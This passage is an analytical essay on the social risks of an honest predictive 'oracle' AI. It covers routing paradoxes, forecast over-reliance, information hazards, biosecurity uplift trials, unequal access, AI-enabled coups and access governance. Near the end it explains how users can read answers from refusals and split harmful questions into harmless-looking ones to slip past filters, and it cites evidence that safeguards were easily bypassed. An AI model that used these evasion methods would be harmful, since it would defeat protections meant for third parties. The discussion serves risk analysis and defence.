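Shared answers can also do harm by leading everyone to make the same choice. Suppose 3,000 drivers cross a city every morning. The northern route starts on a narrow road and ends on a wide one, and the southern route does the reverse. A wide road always takes 35 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each narrow road takes 15 minutes and every journey takes 50.

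Then an app shows them a two-minute side street that connects the end of the first narrow road to the start of the other. Everyone starts using both narrow roads, and the journey now takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to her old route, because that would now take 65 minutes. The app correctly identifies each driver's fastest route, but everyone's journey takes 12 minutes longer than before.

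The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this kind of paradox in 1968. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) extends it to drivers who know about different roads. In one example, some drivers learn about an extra road and start using it, which slows down the drivers already on it. Those drivers then move to another road that the newly informed drivers also use. Travel time rises from 2.5 to 2.75 units for everyone, including the newly informed drivers.

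Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in a class of simple road networks, such as a set of separate parallel roads, extra information can't harm the drivers who get it. In every network outside this class, it can harm them under some combination of travel times. Few real road networks belong to the class, but the proof doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

Simulations suggest that the effects vary a lot between cities. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) modelled morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from several services. In heavy traffic, drivers used up to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road when everyone followed a service than when nobody did. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services still cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions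 most when 20 per cent of drivers used it, and wider use eventually raised them to about 9 per cent above the level with no use. A TomTom service designed to save fuel followed a similar pattern to the others. The simulated routes were based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so a service that reacts as roads fill up might do better.

The council could use an oracle to undo the harm in the side-street example. A driver can ask only about her own choice, and the oracle would correctly tell her that the side street saves her three minutes compared with her old route. But if the council asked about closing the side street, it would correctly be told that everyone would save 12 minutes.

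Another option is to design the information that drivers receive. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of traffic information that keeps roads flowing freely in its model. A numerical example in the paper suggests that such information can reduce total travel time without losing credibility. But designing information this way means choosing what drivers hear in order to change where they go. An oracle that did this on its own initiative would be choosing its answers with their effects in mind.

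### Giving one forecast too much weight

People may also rely on a public forecast more than its accuracy justifies. *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, explains why. In its model, each person has a private estimate of some fact, and everyone sees the same public estimate. People want to be right and to act like everyone else, as an investor might when a share's price depends on what other investors will pay. They give the public estimate extra weight because others have seen it too, which makes it useful for guessing what others will do.

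Suppose matching other people matters three times as much to everyone as being right. If their average squared error without a public forecast is 1, the model gives these results:

| Precision of the public forecast, compared with one private estimate | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 1.00 |
| One-tenth as precise | 29% | 1.33 |
| Equally precise | 80% | 0.68 |
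| Ten times as precise | 98% | 0.10 |

Precision here means one divided by the average squared error. If people cared only about being right, they would give the worst forecast in the table a weight of 9 per cent. Because they also want to match each other, they give it 29 per cent, and their actions end up further from the truth than if nobody had published that forecast.

In 2006 the economist Lars Svensson replied that the model mostly supports publishing forecasts. A slight improvement in the public forecast can do harm only if that forecast is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private estimate. He thought this unlikely for a central bank, which usually knows at least as much about the economy as a typical investor. It would be even less likely for a good oracle.

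Svensson's reply is convincing about the average error, but errors can do more harm when everyone makes them together. Suppose 100 banks forecast house prices independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake in any year. About five banks get into trouble in a typical year, and the rest can take over their customers. If all 100 rely on an oracle with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the average falls to one bank a year. But about once a century all 100 make the same mistake together, so a regulator might reasonably prefer the less accurate independent forecasts.

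### Who decides what to measure?

Hanson proposed futarchy, a system for choosing policies by betting market, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". A trusted oracle could replace the markets. Politicians would no longer need to argue about whether a tax cut would create jobs, only about how much those jobs matter compared with other goals.

Critics of this idea object that values and facts are hard to separate. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of two programmes. An oracle accurately predicts that heart treatment would save 100 people, who would live another 5 years on average, and that a childhood vaccine would save 20 people, who would live another 70. Which group the ministry saves depends on whether it counts lives, which favours heart treatment, or years of life, which favours the vaccine by 1,400 to 500.

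Hanson's system leaves the choice of measure to elected representatives, who can change it if voters dislike the results. This is better than leaving it to an obscure official. But the wording of a question can also settle a dispute about values. If a ministry asks only which of two programmes would do more good, it leaves out the possibility of raising taxes to pay for both, and voters may never hear about that option.

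In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions need procedures people can take part in and understand to be legitimate, and that relying on algorithms could undermine this even where they make better decisions than people. A resident who loses her bus route because of a councillor's argument can look for a flaw in that argument, but if she loses it because an oracle predicted that another route would carry more passengers, she may have only a number to dispute.

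People already accept many forecasts they can't check, from engineers' calculations to a central bank's inflation projections. But they can usually find another expert who disagrees, and they may not be able to once everyone trusts the same oracle. A public oracle would, however, give the resident a way to challenge the council's decision. She could ask what would happen if the council cut a different route, and take the answer to the next meeting. Danaher's objection is therefore weaker when citizens can ask their own questions, but it still applies because they can't follow how the oracle reached its answers.

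Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in her 2026 book *Prophecy* that people often use predictions, which look like knowledge, to exercise power over others. People could use an honest oracle's predictions this way too. If the oracle gives a declining town a 20 per cent chance of recovery, the government may close the town's railway station and spend the money elsewhere. The minister can say she was only following the forecast, but it was her decision to give up on towns with poor prospects. She could have used the same 20 per cent as a reason to spend more on the town.

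### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society even if no AI tried to seize power. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and voting and consumer choice may become less effective. Losing influence in one area could also lead to losing it in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that serve their own interests.

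An oracle that only answers questions would probably have a weaker effect of this kind. It can't drive a lorry or guard a border, so a state would still need workers and soldiers, who could strike or refuse orders. It would mainly replace people who give advice and debate policy, such as economists, civil servants and residents at public hearings. But these people also tell governments unwelcome things, and a minister who trusts the oracle may stop inviting them.

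Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong that he was sceptical of the scenario if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intended. An honest oracle would strengthen his case in one way, because people could ask it whether a proposed change would reduce their influence and oppose the change if so.

However, knowing about the danger might not be enough to stop it. Suppose every ministry would prefer to keep its human advisers, but any ministry that relies on the oracle alone decides faster and wins a larger budget. Each ministry then has a reason to dismiss its advisers, whatever the others do. This is another prisoner's dilemma. A warning that people will lose control "at some point" is as vague as telling the players that they need between 100 and 200 chips. A rule that protected every ministry's advisers could solve the problem, but the ministries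 would have to agree on it while they still had reason to listen to their advisers.

### Governments that already ask AI

Politicians have begun to consult AI, mostly for ideas and drafts. Records that New Scientist obtained in March 2025 showed that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI chatbots for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT".

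Some governments want to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a system that would track the effects of its laws and suggest changes. Estimating the effects a law has had is close to answering a question about consequences, but a system that suggests changes also chooses which options the government sees. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to draft regulations. None of these reports shows that AI advice changed a major national policy, and a prime minister who asks AI for a second opinion may ignore it.

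There is better evidence that AI errors can get into official decisions. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa, after West Midlands Police assessed the match as high-risk. The police evidence included a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had denied that the force used AI, but in January 2026 he told MPs that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The invented match was only part of the police's case, so the group might have barred the supporters without it.

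## When do true answers cause harm, and what if only a few can ask?

A true answer can cause harm by helping someone carry out a harmful plan, or by ending an arrangement that worked only because nobody knew the answer. If only a few people can consult an oracle, they can use its answers to gain money and power at other people's expense. Restricting access makes misuse by outsiders harder but gives more power to those who keep it, so no rule about who may ask removes every danger.

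### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. He catalogued the ways this can happen but didn't try to estimate how common such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

Specific facts can be hazardous, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. A general idea may be enough for someone skilled enough to work out the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. An oracle restricted to questions about consequences doesn't provide blueprints, because the asker has to describe the plan first. But it can confirm that the plan would work, which may be all the asker was unsure about.

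Answers can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods to search through. Anything that singles out the most effective ones shortens the search, even if all the facts were already public. Suppose a government asks an oracle which disasters would damage the country most, so that it can prepare for them. The answers would also be useful to an enemy, and more so if the government chose its questions carefully.

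A rival can do harm with an answer without meaning any. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses to someone who knew more.

Sometimes the answer harms the person who learns it. Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself in 1932, and officials attributed her death to appendicitis. The people who had found her body were then in great danger because they knew the truth. Knowledge can also expose someone to threats. A blackmailer can't use incriminating photographs to pressure a man until the man knows they exist.

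### Testing a plan without trying it

People who attempt something new usually learn by failing, which takes time and money. Failure also protects other people, because a criminal who fails may get caught.

Suppose a fraudster has thought of 50 ways to cheat a bank, but only one would work and he doesn't know which. Each failed attempt carries a 10 per cent chance of arrest. If he tries them in random order, he has only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the one that works before the police arrest him. With a reliable oracle, he could ask about all 50 at home and then try only the one that works.

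The bank could ask the same 50 questions, find its weak point and fix it. A vaccine laboratory could discard most failing candidates without testing them on anyone. An accurate oracle makes trial and error easier for harmful and protective plans alike, and reducing its accuracy would hinder both.

Which side gains more depends partly on who asks first and how long a repair takes. The bank may be able to fix a line of software in an afternoon, but if it has to replace ten million cards, the fraudster may have months. He also needs to find only one weakness the bank hasn't fixed. But the bank can employ a hundred people to ask questions openly, and its questions should be better because it knows far more about its own systems than he does.

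The oracle's accuracy limits both of them, since there may be no record of a fraud that nobody has tried. It would probably do better on plans that depend on well-understood engineering than on those that depend on how a suspicious bank clerk will behave.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some of the best evidence on whether answers alone help people do dangerous work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus, and told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

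The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted about 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether AI made a difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by about three-quarters or made them more than two and a half times as good. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

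They also combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of a task even when they didn't finish it. I think these models probably helped a little, and that the trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely.

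It is less clear why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Another possible reason is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after reviewing the participants' conversations with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers were part of the problem, a reliable oracle would remove that obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers.

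AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people, and everyone knew whether they had AI. But the effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

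The two studies are reasonably consistent. A model can complete most of a task that only requires a correct answer, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the steps. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial can't show how much AI would help such experts.

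Neither study tested an oracle limited to consequence queries. Such an oracle wouldn't write out instructions as the language models could, so the user would have to describe each step, which a trained biologist can do but a complete novice often can't. It might therefore help novices less than a chatbot does and help experts more. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to exist yet, so the 2025 trial is already a weak guide to what the best current systems can do.

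### When everyone would pay not to know

The rule that free information does no harm on average can fail when other people also hear the answer and change what they offer the person who asked. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a whole community might pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet.

In a simple version of the problem, a town has 1,000 residents, each with 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it this year. Residents value money at its square root, so losing 10 hurts them more than gaining 10 helps. An insurer can charge each resident 10, replace everything they lose, and break even on average. If everyone buys this insurance, each resident ends the year with 90, which is worth √90 ≈ 9.49 to them.

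Now suppose an oracle names the 100 people who will lose their money before anyone has bought insurance. No insurer will cover those people for less than the full 100, and the other 900 have no reason to buy a policy. The average value is then:

0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √0 = 9.0

The town is as rich as before, with an average of 90 per person, but nobody can share the risk any more. A resident would get a value of 9.0 from having 81 for certain. Before the announcement, each resident would therefore give up as much as 9 of her 90 to stop the oracle from speaking.

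The announcement does no harm if the residents buy insurance before they ask the oracle, because the unlucky 100 still collect their payments. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already made their trades when news arrives. But an oracle might be able to predict some things about a person at birth, long before she could buy a policy.

The harm also shrinks if people can use the warning to protect themselves. If each of the unlucky 100 could keep an amount s of her money, the average value would be 9 + 0.1 × √s, which is more than 9.49 once s is above about 24. So if a warned resident could keep at least a quarter of her savings, the town would be better off with the oracle even though it had destroyed the insurance market. People can remove most causes of house fires, so an oracle that predicts fires would easily pass this test, but one that predicts an untreatable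 disease might not.

Genetic testing raises the same problem in practice. If insurers and customers both see the results, people whose genes put them at high risk of disease pay far more or can't get cover. If the law keeps insurers from seeing the results, people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance, premiums rise, and healthier people drop out. Emily Oster and colleagues found signs of this in *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2010). People who carried the mutation for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

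Bostrom doesn't expect genetic tests to destroy health insurance, because health also depends heavily on luck and on things other than genes. An oracle could consider more than genes, so it would predict health better than any genetic test. But individual lives have proved so hard to predict that plenty of risk would probably remain to insure.

Other arrangements depend on shared ignorance too. Wealthy voters may support unemployment benefits partly because their own children might need them. Bostrom suggests that this support could weaken if those voters knew that neither their children nor their grandchildren would ever need the benefits. Ignorance can also keep business partners honest. Two firms that expect to go on trading have a reason to treat each other well, but if an oracle tells them the date of their last deal, each can gain by cheating on that one. Since both can foresee this,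 neither has much reason to be honest in the deal before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, so they may stop cooperating immediately.

### When only one person knows

An answer can make one person rich even if it is useless to the community as a whole. In Hirshleifer's example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims to either amount in advance.

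If everybody learns that conditions will be good, claims to bad-year corn become worthless, so everyone ends up with 200 units as before. If only one woman learns it, she can sell her claim to the 80 bad-year units at the old price and use the money to buy 133 more good-year units, which leaves her with 333. Her knowledge produces no corn, so the extra units come from the people she traded with.

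People would therefore spend money to consult an oracle slightly earlier than others, even when society gains nothing from it. Hirshleifer also saw that inventors could profit from knowing something early. Eli Whitney patented a machine for cleaning cotton in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent. But he knew before almost anyone else that cotton land was about to become more valuable, and could have tried to profit by buying some. This would have been risky, because many other things affected prices. The only user of a good oracle would often be in Whitney's position, but with better information about the other risks as well.

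Exclusive access also helps in ordinary bargaining. Suppose a company must fill 1,000 identical jobs, and the lowest salaries its applicants would accept are spread evenly between £30,000 and £40,000. If it can't tell the applicants apart, it has to offer everyone £40,000, which costs £40 million a year. With an oracle, it can ask what would happen if it offered each applicant a particular salary, then pay each one the least she would accept. The average salary falls to £35,000, and the company saves £5 million a year at its workers' expense.

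The company hasn't lied to anybody, and the oracle's answers are true. If the applicants had the same oracle, each could ask what would happen if she held out for more, and the company would lose much of its advantage. Exclusive access would shift a little money in each negotiation, but a company that bargains with millions of workers, suppliers and customers could gain an enormous amount.

### Who owns the oracle?

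Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 paper that whoever controlled the first superintelligent oracle would hold immense power. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues in favor of oracles that designers can build a safe one without first settling what is good. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which values to give an AI that acts by itself, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. This argument makes it more important who owns the oracle.

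This helps the designers, but it also means the oracle will answer a tyrant as accurately as it answers anyone else. The same paper acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone taking over a country has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. They worry about AI workforces that obey a single leader, systems with secretly built-in loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

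An honest oracle that only answers questions could help someone seize power mainly if others couldn't use it. A leader would still need police and soldiers to obey her, but the oracle could tell her how far she could go before they refused. A president who wanted to stay in office beyond her term could ask how the courts, the army and the public would react to each of 500 small rule changes, then make only the ones nobody would resist. If opposition parties could ask too, they could find out where those changes were leading while they could still stop them.

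The prospect of such power could also start a race. Suppose two companies have each nearly finished an oracle, and the gains from owning one are worth 100 in total. A company that skips its final safety tests finishes before a rival that runs them, but its oracle then has a 30 per cent chance of failing completely. If both test or both skip, each is equally likely to finish first. If one company's oracle fails, the other company collects all the gains, provided its own oracle works.

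| What a company expects to gain | The first working oracle takes everything | The gains split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies test | 50 | 50 |
| It skips the tests and its rival doesn't | 70 | 42 |
| It tests and its rival doesn't | 30 | 58 |
| Both companies skip the tests | 45.5 | 45.5 |

If the first company with a working oracle takes everything, each company does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, and both end up with 45.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both tested. If the second company still gets 40 of the 100, each does better by testing. The incentive to rush depends on how much the leader can keep. A law that forced the first owner to sell answers to everyone on equal terms would weaken that incentive and also limit the owner's power.

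Racing can be a mistake even for the leader. Bostrom describes a country whose weapons are already far better than anyone else's. If its discoveries eventually leak, and leak faster when the gap is wide, further research may not widen its lead for long and may only give everyone more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a leader advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument would apply to oracles if rivals could copy a new design within months, although few leaders can be sure how far ahead they are.

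### What a refusal reveals

An oracle could remain open to everyone but refuse dangerous questions. Bengio and colleagues designed a guardrail that compares the predicted risk of a specified harm if the system answers with the risk if it doesn't. If answering raises the risk by more than a set margin, the system gives no prediction.

A refusal can also reveal the answer. Suppose the fraudster asks about his 50 plans, and the oracle refuses only when the true answer is that a plan will probably work. If he gets 49 discouraging answers and one refusal, he knows which plan to use.

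The oracle could disguise the important refusal by also refusing a tenth of the harmless questions at random. It would then refuse about six of his 50 questions, and he could still eliminate the other 44 plans. It would also have to refuse the same questions every time, because otherwise he could repeat all 50 until only one had never been answered.

A safer rule is to refuse every question about defrauding banks, whatever the answer would be. The fraudster then learns nothing about which plan would work, but the bank can't check its defences either. Even then, the rule itself gives something away because, as Bostrom notes, an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example of failed concealment is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban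 it.

Users can also split a harmful question into ones that seem harmless. An oracle should refuse to say what would happen if somebody broke into a particular house at noon on Tuesday. But it might well say whether anyone would sign for a parcel delivered there then, which lets a burglar work out whether the house will be empty. A delivery company has a good reason to ask the same thing, so the oracle can't tell from the wording alone who is asking or why.

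The operator could examine all of a user's questions together. Someone who asks about parcels, dogs and alarm systems at one address looks more suspicious than someone who asks about parcels at a thousand. But the burglar can spread his questions over several accounts or several companies' systems. To stop this, operators would have to verify users' identities and share records of their questions, which would create a database of people's worries and plans. A government could use it to find its critics.

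In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible language models, no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones. The models in the proof are deliberately contrived, so it doesn't show that ordinary filters are useless.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information from language models despite the models' safeguards. They were working on assigned problems, not planning an attack, but the finding suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 would not have stopped a patient user from learning a lot.

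### Open or restricted access

Open access gives the fraudster and the bank the same oracle, and job applicants the same answers as employers. It is the best protection against a small group that wants to use an oracle to dominate everybody else. But one person can cause some harms alone. If ten million people can use an oracle and one in a million wants to cause a disaster, ten such people have access, and the well-meaning majority may not be able to stop them.

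Restricting access would exclude most of those ten, but the operator would have to decide whom to trust. In 2026 some AI developers were moving towards restricted access for biology. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that autumn with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind plans to give it trusted access to its most advanced Gemini models and to its specialised scientific models. Such arrangements let a developer give vetted researchers abilities that it might not want to offer the public.

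This gives people who make vaccines and detect outbreaks a chance to ask first. Even a few months' head start could be valuable, because attackers may eventually get similar answers from another system. But the head start helps only if the people with access can fix what they find in that time. Hindustan Times also reports RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough. RAND recommends combining restricted access with screening of the materials people would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Screening seems especially useful against misuse of an oracle, since someone who has learned a dangerous method must still get the materials.

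The case for restricting access is much weaker for ordinary questions about public policy. Knowing how a road charge would affect traffic would not help anyone kill thousands of people, but if only the government knew, it could win almost every argument about the charge. A sensible arrangement would therefore let everyone ask most questions, and limit access only where one person could use an answer to do immense harm. Some policy questions also carry that risk. Residents have a strong claim to know how well their city would cope with an epidemic, but an attacker could use the most detailed answers to find where it would cope worst.

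Where access has to be restricted, the greatest risk is that one group controls both the oracle and the rules for using it. A legislature could require the operator to give courts, opposition parties and independent auditors the same access as ministers, and to keep a record of official questions for them to inspect. If the president's office had asked about 500 ways to extend her term, an auditor could tell from the record what she was planning. Ministers might then ask fewer questions in writing, or have a friendly company ask for them, so the rule would have to cover the company's records too.
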